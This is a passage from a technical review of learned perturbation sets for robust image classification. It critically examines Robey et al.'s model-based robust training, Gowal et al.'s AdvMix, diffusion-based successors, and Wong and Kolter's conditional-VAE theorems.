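MRT and MDA beat ERM on every shift, by 8 to 40 percentage points, while PGD is about as good as ERM. MAT does worse than both ERM and PGD on SVHN contrast, and worse than ADDA on SVHN brightness, so Robey and colleagues' claim that their algorithms beat the baselines in every scenario is not quite right.

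ADDA looks like a weak baseline here. On CURE-TSR snow it scored 16.1%, while ERM, which doesn't train on the snowy images, scored 52.0%. With a gap this large, ADDA probably matched features of one class to features of another, or needed better tuning.

The SVHN and GTSRB experiments also lack an obvious baseline. Adding a random constant to every pixel, or stretching the range of intensities, would imitate much of the change in brightness or contrast without a generative network. The results show that training on varied images helps with these shifts, but not whether the variation had to be learned. The case for a learned G is stronger for snow and haze.

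A learned G can also break a misleading link between condition and label. In one of Robey's MNIST experiments, zeros had red backgrounds in training and all other digits had blue ones, while every test digit had a red background. ERM and PGD both scored 9.8%, the share of zeros in the test set, so they had presumably learned to classify any image with a red background as a zero. MUNIT had learned to put either colour behind any digit, and MRT and MDA scored over 97%.

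### Weather more severe than in training

Light snow is easier to photograph than heavy snow, so Robey and colleagues tested whether mild examples prepare a classifier for severe ones. They learned G from unlabelled CURE-TSR images at level 0 (no snow) and level 2, and trained a classifier with MRT on labelled level 0 images. For ERM and PGD, they used labelled images from both levels, which is more information than MRT had. They tested the classifiers on images from levels 3 to 5.

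In a similar experiment in Robey's thesis, every method received the same labelled images, from levels 0 and 1. The table compares percentage accuracy at level 5 in the two experiments.

| Condition | Paper: ERM | Paper: PGD | Paper: MRT | Thesis: ERM | Thesis: PGD | Thesis: MRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9 | 61.8 | 70.7 | 52.8 | 56.1 | 68.4 |
| Haze | 47.5 | 53.4 | 70.1 | 51.2 | 51.1 | 60.4 |
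| Decolorization | 78.8 | 64.9 | 89.4 | 69.5 | 74.3 | 80.6 |
| Rain | 66.9 | 60.5 | 74.8 | 80.4 | 81.3 | 81.6 |

MRT leads in every row, with wide margins for snow and haze in both experiments. Its advantage generally grows with severity. In the paper, MRT beat the better baseline at level 3 by only 1.5 points in snow and 0.1 in haze, compared with 8.9 and 16.7 at level 5.

The rain results are less convincing than the snow result, which is nearly the same in the paper and the thesis. On rain, MRT leads ERM by 7.9 points in the paper but by 1.2 in the thesis. ERM also scored 80.4% after training on level 1 rain and 66.9% after training on level 2, although level 2 is closer to the test condition. Some other part of the set-up must have changed between the versions, and the ERM result in the paper may understate what standard training can do.

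CURE-TSR's severity levels vary only the strength of one rendered effect. This makes extrapolation easier than it would be outdoors, where a blizzard also changes the light, covers parts of the sign and blurs the lens.

### ImageNet-C and the AugMix baseline

Robey and colleagues used ImageNet to test whether G works for classes it has never seen. For each corruption, they learned G from ten ImageNet classes and the same ten classes in ImageNet-C. They then trained a ResNet-50, a standard large image classifier, on clean images from 50 other classes and tested it on corrupted images from those 50. The baselines were ERM and AugMix, which mixes ordinary image transformations and needs no examples of the corruption. Accuracy is again in per cent.

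| Corruption | ERM | AugMix | MDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 20.9 | 1.10 | 31.1 |
| Contrast | 41.1 | 0.72 | 50.0 |
| Brightness | 26.9 | 0.56 | 53.0 |
| Fog | 8.7 | 29.1 | 24.6 |
| Frost | 16.3 | 29.5 | 36.0 |

MDA improves on ERM by 9 to 26 points on classes that were not in G's training data. This is good evidence that G learned something about the corruption itself and not just about the ten kinds of object it was trained on.

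The AugMix results for snow, contrast and brightness cannot be valid measurements of the method, because they are below chance. With 50 equally common classes, random guessing scores 2%, and AugMix scored between 0.56% and 1.10%. Its top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose label is among the classifier's five best guesses, was between 5.2% and 8.3%, compared with 10% for chance. AugMix does not use G, so a single trained network could have served for all five rows. It is hard to see how such a network could reach 29% in fog and less than 1% under a change in brightness, which is normally one of the mildest corruptions. A mismatch between the class numbering in training and testing could produce such scores, as could failed training runs.

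Other evidence supports the same conclusion. In *AugMix* (2019), Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on ImageNet-C, and Kireev and colleagues found AugMix nearly 5 points better than standard training on corrupted images from 100 ImageNet classes. Robey and colleagues ran the public AugMix code with its default settings and accepted the low scores as a sign that the method fails on some corruptions.

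Only fog and frost are left for a comparison with AugMix. MDA had a perturbation model of the test corruption in both cases, but it beats AugMix only in frost, by 6.5 points, and loses by 4.5 in fog. The experiment therefore supports MDA over standard training but doesn't show that it is better than AugMix. The table also omits accuracy on clean images, so it is unclear how much of ERM's low accuracy is due to the corruption and how much to training on only 50 classes.

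### Combining models and moving them to new datasets

Several conditions often change at once, and training data may contain each change but not the combination. Robey and colleagues handle this by applying one learned model to the output of another:

G(x, z) = G1( G2(x, z), z )

On SVHN, they trained classifiers on images that were dark or had low contrast, and tested them on images that were both bright and high in contrast. ERM scored 54.9% and MDA 67.2%. On ImageNet, they combined pairs of corruptions. MDA improved on ERM most for increased brightness with reduced contrast, where accuracy rose from 13.6% to 49.9%. It also raised accuracy from 8.4% to 23.2% for reduced contrast with fog, from 50.3% to 58.8% for brightness with fog, and from 53.3% to 58.3% for brightness with snow. The last three pairs use the mildest severity, which may be why ERM did better on brightness with snow than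 it had on either corruption alone in the earlier test.

In this formula both models receive the same z, which restricts what the combination can produce. For example, if a high first coordinate means strong brightening in G1 and weak snow in G2, the combined model never produces a very bright image with heavy snow. Giving each model its own z would remove the restriction with almost no extra work, though it would double the number of dimensions to search.

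A G learned on one dataset can also be used on another. A model learned on MNIST that changes blue backgrounds to red raised accuracy on K-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, from 47.9% to 89.3% with MDA. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, MRT raised accuracy from 69.3% to 81.4%, although Robey et al. note that the translated images lose some detail. A brightness model learned from German traffic signs raised accuracy on darkened CURE-TSR signs from 47.6% to 73.0%.

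Transfer works less well when the datasets differ more. On snowy CURE-TSR signs, ERM scored 52.0%. MDA scored 62.2% with a snow model learned from ImageNet photographs and 74.5% with one learned from CURE-TSR itself. The ImageNet snow model thus delivered a little under half of the gain, which is still useful to someone who has no snowy pictures of traffic signs.

### Why gradient search often loses to random sampling

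MAT did worse than MRT on four of the seven shifts in the first table. This is unexpected, because gradient search is the strongest practical way to find high-loss inputs in norm balls. The difference was clearest on SVHN, where MAT reached 55.2% for contrast and 52.2% for brightness, compared with 74.3% and 70.9% for MRT. MAT did better on GTSRB brightness, by 14 points.

Robey's explanation is that MAT searches only locally. It starts at z = 0 and moves to a nearby maximum of the loss, so the classifier may train on only a narrow range of conditions, whereas random draws cover the whole of Z. This fits the experiments of Engstrom and colleagues on rotations and shifts, in which gradient search got stuck and ten random tries found far worse cases.

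An experiment on the number of steps does not fit so well. On SVHN brightness, MAT scored 81.9% with one gradient step, 75.6% with five, 75.7% with ten, 79.9% with 20 and 76.3% with 50. A single step from z = 0 should produce the least varied images, unless the step is very large, yet it did as well as random sampling and better than any longer search. Robey and colleagues suggest that more steps find harder conditions. The gradient may also lead to values of z for which G produces distorted or unreadable images, and training on those would teach the classifier little about bright photographs. Comparing the loss each search reaches and looking at the images would help decide between these explanations.

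The same experiment also casts doubt on the size of the gap between MAT and MRT. With ten steps or samples, MAT scores 75.7% and MRT 82.6%, compared with the 52.2% and 70.9% above on nominally the same shift. The paper does not explain the difference. MRT and MDA with k = 1 are the same algorithm and scored 81.2% and 81.7%, so differences of half a point are probably noise, but noise does not explain the 23-point difference in MAT's scores.

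Every table in the experiments reports average accuracy on images from B, and none reports accuracy under the worst z for each image. MDA trains for an average, but MAT trains for the worst case, which the experiments don't measure. The tables therefore show which algorithm is most useful for ordinary photographs from B, but not which one best solves the min-max objective that motivates the method.

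MRT with one draw generally did slightly better than MRT with ten, which suggests to Robey that variety in the training images may matter more than difficulty. But MRT selects whole batches, so ten draws hardly make the images more difficult. As expected, the two versions stayed within about 2 points of each other in all twelve single-dataset experiments in the thesis. Engstrom and colleagues picked the worst of ten rotations and shifts separately for each image, and this beat training on random ones, especially in worst-case accuracy. Difficulty may well help when the worst version of each image is selected separately, particularly if the test measures the worst case.

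### How the quality of G affects robustness

Robey and colleagues tested the effect of G's quality by training MUNIT on SVHN contrast and saving copies after 10, 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 steps. They trained five classifiers with MRT using each copy. Accuracy on high-contrast images rose with the number of MUNIT steps. After 10 steps, G produced random noise, and the classifier did about as well as one trained without G. After 4,000 steps, G changed the contrast and kept the digit intact.

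A useless G did little harm here, presumably because half of the training loss still came from unaltered images. A G that produced convincing images of the wrong digit could do more damage, since the classifier would train on them with incorrect labels.

The number of training steps is only a rough measure of quality, and the experiment covers a single shift. All eight copies of G also came from a run that used examples of the right change, and they differ in how well they had learned to alter contrast. We therefore cannot predict from this experiment what happens when G has learned one change thoroughly and the classifier is tested on another.

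## Mixing the latent factors of a generator: Gowal et al.

MUNIT can add snow to a photograph only after training on a separate collection of snowy photographs. AdvMix, which Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019) introduce in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, uses the variety within a single collection instead. If some faces in the collection appear in warm light and others in cold light, a suitable generator can redraw any of the faces in either light.

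### Splitting an image into label and nuisance

The method assumes that a decoder, dec, can produce every image x from a code with two parts, and that the label depends only on the first part:

x = dec(z_label, z_nuisance)

P(y | z_label, z_nuisance) = P(y | z_label)

Researchers call a code disentangled when its parts control separate properties of the image. These parts may still be correlated. If most threes in a dataset are green, colour helps predict the digit, but it adds no information about it once the shape is known.

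Under this assumption, an ideal classifier gives the same answer whatever nuisance code the decoder receives. The perturbation set of x therefore contains every image with the same z_label:

S(x) = { dec(z_label, z) : z in Z }

Here Z is the set of allowed nuisance codes. Putting S(x) into the min-max objective gives the semantic adversarial risk, which training minimizes over the classifier's weights:

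E over (x, y) of [ max over z in Z of loss(h(dec(z_label, z)), y) ]

The perturbation model is G(x, z) = dec(enc(x)_label, z), where enc(x)_label is the label part of x's code. AdvMix replaces the entire nuisance part of the code with z, so the new image need not be close to x in any norm.

A popular augmentation method, mixup, also combines two training images, A and B, but it blends their pixels and their labels:

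x_new = λ · x_A + (1 − λ) · x_B

y_new = λ · y_A + (1 − λ) · y_B

With λ = 0.7, mixup blends a three and an eight into one image with the label "70% three, 30% eight". AdvMix would draw the three in the colours of the eight and keep the label "three". In a toy example with four clusters, mixup fills the empty space between the clusters, while AdvMix adds points inside them. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because AdvMix uses knowledge of which coordinate determines the label.

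Invariant risk minimization (IRM), proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for a predictor that works across several datasets, called environments, collected under different conditions. It requires a record of which environment each image came from. AdvMix creates its own environments by applying different nuisance codes to the same images. It picks the worst code separately for each image, so its risk is at least as high as that of the worst single environment.

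### The StyleGAN implementation

StyleGAN is a GAN that Karras and colleagues published in 2019. A small network called map turns a random vector u of 512 numbers into a style code of the same length. A second network then builds the image from coarse to fine. Each of its 18 layers receives a copy of the style code, but different layers can also receive different codes. The coarse layers control features such as pose, and the fine layers mainly control the colour scheme.

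AdvMix uses the codes of the coarse layers as z_label and those of the fine layers as z_nuisance. For faces, the fine layers in the paper are those with resolutions from 128 by 128 to 1024 by 1024. The published code replaces the last ten layers, which would also include those at 64 by 64, since StyleGAN has two layers per resolution. The classifier receives every image shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes most of the fine texture and leaves mainly the changes in colour and lighting.

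A real photograph has no style code, so AdvMix must find one. It starts from the average code and adjusts it over 2,000 steps to make the generated image resemble the photograph in its pixels and the activations it produces in an image-recognition network. Several codes can generate the same image, and some don't mix well. AdvMix therefore also gives the fine layers a random style at every step and uses a second loss to penalize differences between the restyled image and the photograph. This pushes as much of the content as possible into the coarse layers, which should help preserve the label, although the loss doesn't use labels.

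AdvMix creates each replacement style by drawing a new random vector u and using map(u) for the fine layers, rather than taking the style from another training photograph. Nearly all such vectors have a length close to √512, or about 22.6, and StyleGAN was trained on vectors of this length. The search therefore starts from typical styles, whereas the cubes of Robey and colleagues contain only a small share of the codes that MUNIT was trained on.

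The general method finds the worst style by projected gradient ascent over Z. For each image, the implementation draws five random styles and refines each with seven gradient steps. Each step changes every coordinate by 0.005, and no coordinate may end up more than 0.03 from its starting value. The classifier then trains on the variant with the highest loss. The search avoids two weaknesses of Robey and colleagues' algorithms by using several starting points and selecting the worst case for each image instead of each batch.

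### Coloured digits

For their first experiment, Gowal and colleagues coloured the MNIST digits. They drew each training digit's colour from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ around the mean colour for its class. At σ = 0, colour identifies the class perfectly, and a larger σ weakens the link. They coloured the test digits at random. For each σ, they trained a new StyleGAN on the biased training set and treated only its last resolution as nuisance.

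AdvMix beat ERM, mixup and norm-bounded adversarial training at every σ, and so did RandMix, a baseline that applies one random style to each image without any search. Their lead was largest when the bias was strongest. The two did about equally well because the generator produced every colour about equally often.

Gowal et al. biased the generator to separate the two. In one test, they trained it mostly on zeros, or mostly on zeros and ones, so that it rarely produced the colours of other digits. In another, they used only red, green and blue, made most of the generator's training digits red, and replaced the convolutional classifier with a linear one. The table gives accuracy on test digits in per cent.

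| Classifier | Generator's training data | RandMix | AdvMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Unbiased | 99.11 | 99.19 |
| Convolutional | Mostly zeros and ones | 98.87 | 99.07 |
| Convolutional | Mostly zeros | 97.63 | 98.79 |
| Linear | Unbiased | 88.55 | 85.07 |
| Linear | 99% red | 83.18 | 85.02 |
| Linear | 99.9% red | 53.56 | 85.00 |

The linear classifier's accuracy with AdvMix hardly changes as green and blue become rare. This is the main practical argument for worst-case training here, because the worst case depends on which colours the generator can produce, not how often it produces them. But with an unbiased generator, AdvMix does 3.5 points worse than RandMix, which the researchers attribute to unstable adversarial training.

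In the last row, the generator produces red 99.9% of the time, so five random draws include another colour for only about 0.5% of images. RandMix drew other colours about twice as often in the 99% row and still did slightly worse than AdvMix did in the last row. The gradient steps in the search therefore probably contribute something beyond the extra draws, but no experiment tests the draws alone to confirm this.

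### Faces

CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. Gowal and colleagues trained classifiers for smiling and for three other attributes, which they did not name because the labels have sensitive connotations. The table gives error rates in per cent. For the "restyled" rows, an attack used ten random draws per image to search for a style that makes the classifier mislabel the image.

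| Attribute and test images | ERM | PGD, 4/255 | RandMix | AdvMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute 1, original | 3.51 | 4.66 | 3.30 | 2.44 |
| Attribute 1, restyled | 59.65 | 51.09 | 60.59 | 15.71 |
| Smiling, original | 9.78 | 8.89 | 9.64 | 7.71 |
| Smiling, restyled | 81.40 | 39.07 | 76.49 | 25.45 |
| Attribute 3, original | 16.48 | 18.57 | 15.51 | 14.35 |
| Attribute 3, restyled | 96.69 | 47.08 | 96.81 | 30.45 |
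| Attribute 4, original | 21.95 | 23.39 | 23.59 | 20.53 |
| Attribute 4, restyled | 99.77 | 90.26 | 99.58 | 52.05 |

The paper's headline figure is a 21% relative reduction in the smile detector's error, which fell by about 2 points, from 9.78% to 7.71%. The relative reductions for the other attributes were 30%, 13% and 6%.

The difference is much larger on the restyled images. An attacker could make the standard smile detector fail on 81% of faces, compared with 25% for AdvMix. RandMix barely helped, although it trained on the same kinds of style. Norm-bounded training did better than RandMix by 9 to 50 points on all four attributes, which suggests that the attack works partly through small, precisely chosen changes.

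The researchers inspected the attacks on the smile detector and noticed that brighter skin and rosy cheeks made the detector more likely to predict "smiling". They suspect it had learned to recognize flash photography, which is common on occasions when people smile.

### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

Norm-bounded adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unmodified images, but AdvMix lowered the error on both original and restyled faces. Gowal and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness do not necessarily conflict. There is a good theoretical reason to expect this, since a realistic, correctly labeled restyled face could have been in the test set, and a classifier that gets it wrong is less accurate than it could be. Experiments in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) support this argument. Ordinary adversarial examples lay outside the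 set of natural-looking images, and training on adversarial examples found inside that set improved generalization.

The CelebA results are weaker evidence than they look. The gains on original images are only 1 to 2 points, and the paper does not report how much results vary between training runs. Norm-bounded training at 4/255 also improved the smile detector, which contradicts the researchers' claim that it consistently traded accuracy for robustness. Comments in the published code refer to a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ, a separate face dataset that may have given AdvMix extra information. But RandMix presumably used the same generator and gained little, so the extra faces can't fully explain AdvMix's gains.

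Robustness and average accuracy can still conflict when a nuisance also predicts the label in the test set. If party photographs are as common there as in the training set, a smile detector that ignores the flash loses useful information. It will do better on smiling faces in daylight but may do worse on average.

### Whether the nuisance layers leave the label alone

AdvMix trains on each restyled image with its original label, and nobody checked that the label still applied. Gowal and colleagues assume that the fine layers don't affect the label, but concede that a suitable disentangled code is rarely available. The assumption is plausible for smiling but would fail for lipstick or grey hair, which are also CelebA attributes. Readers can't judge it for the three unnamed attributes. Where it fails, training produces the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues found in norm balls.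 The lower error on original images suggests that this was not a serious problem here.

In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) measured how well the codes of StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN, separate 25 facial attributes. On a scale where 1 means that each coordinate captures at most one attribute, the per-layer codes that AdvMix manipulates scored 0.54, while a more detailed set of controls, with one number for each channel in a layer, scored 0.63. AdvMix replaces whole layers, so entangled coordinates within a layer are not a problem as long as the fine layers together don't encode the label. Wu and colleagues found that the controls for particular regions, such as the mouth, were nearly all in the middle layers, which suggests that replacing the fine layers is unlikely to change whether a face is smiling.

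Training-set statistics cannot show whether restyling an image preserves its label. In the coloured digits with σ = 0, for example, colour predicts the label perfectly although it is a nuisance factor. A direct test would be to ask people to label a sample of restyled images, as Tramèr and colleagues did for their altered digits.

The generator can also pass on bias from its training data. AdvMix can handle rare colours, but it cannot find a colour that the generator never produces. In *Diffusing DeBias*, Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025) deliberately use the tendency of generative models to learn bias. They train a heavily biased classifier on generated images, then use it to help remove the bias from another classifier.

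A biased generator can still be useful if someone controls what it produces. The medical-imaging study *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) created an artificial link between sex and disease in the training data, trained generators on that data, and then generated images with the opposite imbalance. Adding these images improved the disease classifier at every level of bias tested, but the approach requires knowing which link to reverse.

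### What unlabelled images can reveal

A generator trained on unlabelled images may have no reason to separate nuisance from label. Suppose it has two independent, normally distributed coordinates, a for lighting and b for smiling. Now define

c = (a + b)/√2 and d = (a − b)/√2

The variables c and d are also independent and normally distributed. A second generator could take c and d as inputs, compute a and b from them, and produce exactly the same images with the same frequencies. Changing c alone in this generator alters both the lighting and the smile. The images alone therefore cannot determine which of the two generators a method should learn.

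*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that this problem is general. For any set of two or more independent latent coordinates, there is an equivalent set in which every coordinate depends on all the original ones. The result doesn't rely on the rotational symmetry of the normal distribution, and a longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), notes that it also covers uniform distributions. Unsupervised disentanglement is therefore impossible without assumptions about the model and the data, though it may work in practice when those assumptions fit.

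AdvMix makes two such assumptions. StyleGAN's design ties each part of the code to a resolution, and a person decides which resolutions are nuisance. With σ = 0, shape and colour predict the digit equally well, and only that decision makes the classifier use shape. If the task were to classify colour instead, the layers that control colour would have to be part of z_label.

A little supervision can replace some of these assumptions. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019), Shu, Chen and colleagues analyse three kinds: labels for some of the factors, pairs of images that share a factor, and pairs ranked by a factor. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) shows that pairs of images are enough if the two images in each pair share some factors, even if nobody knows which or how many. This guarantee depends on technical assumptions that real photographs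 may not meet.

Separate, unpaired collections, such as those MUNIT uses, provide less information. *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (2024) points out that earlier guarantees for this case required knowing the numbers of content and style dimensions, and it removes that requirement. Those guarantees also generally assumed that content and style are independent, which *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) considers restrictive because lighting, for example, naturally depends on the objects in a scene.

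### Successors with more layers, prompts and diffusion models

In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) keep StyleGAN but drop the encoding step, which they consider too much computation for large datasets. They start from randomly generated images and change the coarse layers as well as the fine ones, usually with 2 to 10 gradient steps. They argue that coarse changes don't alter the label if the search is short. However, some of their coarse changes insert or remove objects, so whether the label stays the same depends on the task.

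Later work mostly uses diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. Text-to-image versions such as Stable Diffusion follow a written prompt, so a researcher can ask for fog or a forest without collecting examples. In *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models*, Yeo, Atanov and colleagues (2024) search for prompts whose images raise the classifier's loss. They also steer the search towards a target distribution, because many difficult images are unrelated to the conditions of interest.

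The recent method most similar to AdvMix is *PAPT++* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). It first uses Stable Diffusion to generate 32 reference images per class, then adjusts Stable Diffusion to produce images with a high loss under the current classifier, with a penalty for drifting away from the references. Over eight rounds, the classifier trains on the new images and the search for high-loss images adapts to the updated classifier. *PAPT++* generates images from a class name instead of altering a given photograph, so it has a perturbation set for each class rather than for each input.

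They tested the method on PACS, a dataset of seven classes that each appear as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained the classifier on one style and tested it on the other three. They also measured how often CLIP, a model that matches images to text, assigned the generated images to the intended class. Both columns are percentages.

| Generated training images | Intended class, according to CLIP | PACS accuracy |
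|---|---|---|
| Reference images only | 90.3 | 67.49 |
| Penalty, no search for high loss | 93.1 | 72.67 |
| Search, no penalty | 61.8 | 70.65 |
| Search and penalty | 87.5 | 73.43 |

These figures are relevant to the question that AdvMix left open. An unconstrained search for difficult images often finds ones that no longer show the original class. Even the constrained search may have mislabelled up to one image in eight, although some of these apparent errors will be CLIP's mistakes. The full method scored 26.8 points above the 46.60% reached by training without generated images, but searching for high loss contributed only 0.8 of those points. On VLCS, a benchmark of photographs from four sources, the search added 2.0 points.

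PAPT++ reached 82.3% on CIFAR10-C without training on the corruptions, compared with 68.9% for ERM. In experiments by Kireev and colleagues, AugMix reached 86.6%, but standard training also did better there, at 74.5%. This rough comparison gives no evidence that a large diffusion model beats simple image transformations on these corruptions. Stable Diffusion was also trained on a huge collection of web images, which surely included sketches and cartoons, so the test styles were new only to the classifier.

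Another approach defines the nuisance with a mask. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) use a segmentation model to find the object in each photograph and a diffusion model to paint four new backgrounds from prompts such as "lake" or "forest". The object's pixels stay the same, which protects the label far better than replacing StyleGAN layers does, but the method can't vary the lighting on the object. The researchers first train the network to give similar internal representations to the same object on different backgrounds, and then train it to classify with GroupDRO, which gives more weight to groups with high loss.

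They report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of class and background. On Waterbirds, where most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, it rose from 70.8% with ERM to 92.5% with their method. GroupDRO already reached 91.6% without any generated images, and only 89.6% when the generated images were added as ordinary training data. The benefit was clearer on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog images in different surroundings, where their method reached 81.7% and GroupDRO 67.1%. The method needs background labels for the training images.

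*Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) does the reverse. The method keeps the background, repaints the animal as the other class and changes the label. Because the repainting sometimes fails, it discards images on which the original classifier's response hasn't changed in the right way. In the comparison by Yadav and colleagues, it reached 88.4% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on MetaShift.

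In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) use neither masks nor background labels. They cluster the training images by their features, teach Stable Diffusion a new word for each cluster, and generate extra images mainly for the small clusters. They acknowledge that a small cluster may reflect an unusual pose instead of a misleading background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.2% to 89.5% on Waterbirds, and from 44.6% to 85.7% on a CelebA task of recognizing blond hair, but average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.5% to 90.1%. Most blond people in the dataset are women, so a classifier that stops using sex as a clue loses accuracy on the typical faces that dominate the average.

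## Perturbation sets learned from before-and-after pairs: Wong and Kolter

Wong and Kolter learn their perturbation model from pairs of images of the same scene, one before a change and one after, which show the change directly. AdvMix instead relies on a person to decide which layers of a generator represent the nuisance variation, and MUNIT is trained to infer the change from two unrelated collections of photographs. Wong and Kolter also propose two tests of how well a learned perturbation set matches real variation, and prove that a well-trained generator of their type passes both.

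Unpaired data can fit several perturbation models equally well. Suppose brightness is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 in clear scenes and 3 in snowy ones. The rules x + 3 and 3 − x both turn the clear distribution into the snowy one, but 3 − x makes the brightest clear scenes the darkest snowy ones. A single pair with brightness 1 before and 4 after rules out 3 − x. *Contrastive Mixture of Posteriors for Counterfactual Inference, Data Integration and Fairness* (2021) likewise constructs two conditional VAEs that fit unpaired data equally well but make different predictions for the same input.

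### Two tests of a learned set

In symbols, the learned perturbation set of an image x is

S(x) = { G(x, z) : ‖z‖ ≤ eps }

where ‖z‖ is the l2 norm of the latent code. For a real pair, x and its perturbed version x̃, the set has the necessary subset property at error δ if some member lies within δ of x̃:

min over ‖z‖ ≤ eps of distance(G(x, z), x̃) ≤ δ

A set containing every possible image would pass this test with zero error, so Wong and Kolter add a test that penalizes sets for being too broad. They treat G(x, z) as the centre of a normal distribution over images and draw z at random from the ball. The set has the sufficient likelihood property if the average probability density at x̃ is high enough:

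E over z of [ p(x̃ | z, x) ] ≥ δ

Here δ is a separate threshold. A set that contains everything does badly, because only a tiny share of its members resemble x̃.

The likelihood test is an average, which limits its value for adversarial training. If 1% of the codes in the ball produced unrecognizable images, the average density would fall by only about 1%, but a search for the highest loss would lead directly to those codes. Wong and Kolter acknowledge that their training does not bound the largest distance between x̃ and a member of the set. They illustrate this with a function that has a narrow spike of height a but an average of at most 1/a. If a is 100, the function peaks at 100 but averages at most 0.01.

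They add that a small maximum distance is not always desirable, since a set of rotations must contain images far from any given x̃. That is true, but neither test can distinguish a legitimate distant image from a nonsensical one, because neither uses the label. The pairs show that real perturbed images keep their label, but we can only assume the same of the images that the generator produces between and beyond them.

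### From the autoencoder to a standard ball

In the conditional VAE, the encoder, prior and decoder are all normal distributions. With c as the raw latent code, they are:

encoder: q(c | x̃, x) = N( μ(x̃, x), σ²(x̃, x) )

prior: p(c | x) = N( μ(x), σ²(x) )

decoder: p(x̃ | c, x) = N( dec(x, c), I )

The decoder's variance is fixed at 1, so its negative log-likelihood is half the squared error plus a constant. Maximizing the VAE's training bound therefore means minimizing

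E over c from q of [ ½ · ‖x̃ − dec(x, c)‖² ] + KL(q, p)

The prior's centre and spread depend on x, so the same raw code can be ordinary for one photograph and extreme for another. Wong and Kolter therefore measure each coordinate from the prior's mean, in units of its standard deviation:

G(x, z) = dec(x, μ(x) + σ(x) · z)

If the prior has mean 5 and standard deviation 2 in some coordinate, z = 1.5 there gives a raw code of 8. Under the prior, z has a standard normal distribution for every image, so the same ball can be used for all of them. Methods designed for l2 balls then work unchanged on the combined function h(G(x, z)), with z in place of the pixels. These include adversarial training with PGD and randomized smoothing, and Wong and Kolter use the latter to obtain certificates.

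VAEs are known for producing blurry images, but this one largely avoids the problem because its decoder receives x and only has to learn how to change it. Training also penalizes the VAE for every perturbed image it reproduces badly, so it is less likely than a GAN to omit rare conditions.

The radius eps comes from the data. The encoder maps each pair in a validation set to a mean code, and eps is the largest distance of any such code from the prior's centre:

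eps = max over pairs of ‖ (μ(x̃, x) − μ(x)) / σ(x) ‖

In a tutorial on the method, Wong and Kolter (2020) apply this to a picture of a frog with 12 corrupted versions. The farthest code lies at 10.6, so they set eps to 11. For the full CIFAR10-C experiment, eps is 28, although half of the codes lie within 3.9 and three quarters within 10.2. A few extreme images determine the size of the set. Wong and Kolter accept this because they think a set that is too large is generally safer than one that is too small.

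### The two theorems

The theorems connect the training objective to the two tests. For a given pair, let D be the average squared error when the decoder uses codes drawn from the encoder's distribution, and let the KL divergence in coordinate i be at most K_i/2. Choose any r, and let P be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies within distance r of its centre. Theorem 1 guarantees a code z with

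‖z‖ ≤ B · r + √(Σ K_i) and ‖G(x, z) − x̃‖² ≤ D / P

B is the largest ratio of the encoder's standard deviation to the prior's that the K_i allow, and is never below 1. As D and the K_i approach zero, the radius approaches r and the error approaches zero.

The proof first finds a code with low squared error near the encoder's mean. A ball of radius r around that mean, measured in the encoder's standard deviations, contains a share P of the encoder's codes. If all of them had a squared error above D/P, they alone would contribute more than P · D/P = D to the average, which is impossible, so at least one code in the ball has a squared error of D/P or less.

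The perturbation set, however, is centred on the prior's mean, so the proof has to bound the code's distance from that mean. By the triangle inequality, this distance is at most the code's distance from the encoder's mean plus the distance between the two means. A distance of r in the encoder's units is at most B · r in the prior's units.

The KL divergence limits both B and the distance between the means. In one coordinate, let s be the ratio of the two standard deviations and d the difference between the means in the prior's units. Then

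2 · KL = d² + (s² − 1 − log s²)

Both d² and the part in brackets are nonnegative, so each is at most K_i. Summing the bound on d² over the coordinates and taking the square root gives the term √(Σ K_i). The bound on the part in brackets keeps s near 1 when K_i is small.

Theorem 2 shows that random codes from the ball of radius r have an average squared error of at most H · D/P, where H grows exponentially with r and the K_i. The proof bounds the ratio of the prior's density to the encoder's, which could grow without limit in the tails if the codes were not restricted to a ball.

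### What the theorems guarantee for the trained model

On CIFAR10-C, the average KL divergence on test images is 69.3. For a pair with that divergence, Σ K_i is at least 138.6, so the second term of the radius in Theorem 1 is at least √138.6, or 11.8. The largest radius in the robustness tests is 10.2, so the theorem cannot guarantee, for any r, that those tests cover a good approximation of such a corrupted image. The paper's appendix omits the factor of one half in the definition of K_i. Leaving it out would reduce the term's lower bound to 8.3, but the formula for the divergence requires the factor.

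The term B · r makes the guaranteed radius much larger. The latent space has about 500 dimensions, and a ball containing half of a standard normal distribution there has a radius of about 22. Since B is at least 1, the guaranteed radius is at least 34, well above the 28 that Wong and Kolter use for training. To bring the total down to 28, r would have to be about 16, but a ball of that size contains less than 10⁻¹⁸ of the distribution, so the error bound D/P would be more than 10¹⁸ times D.

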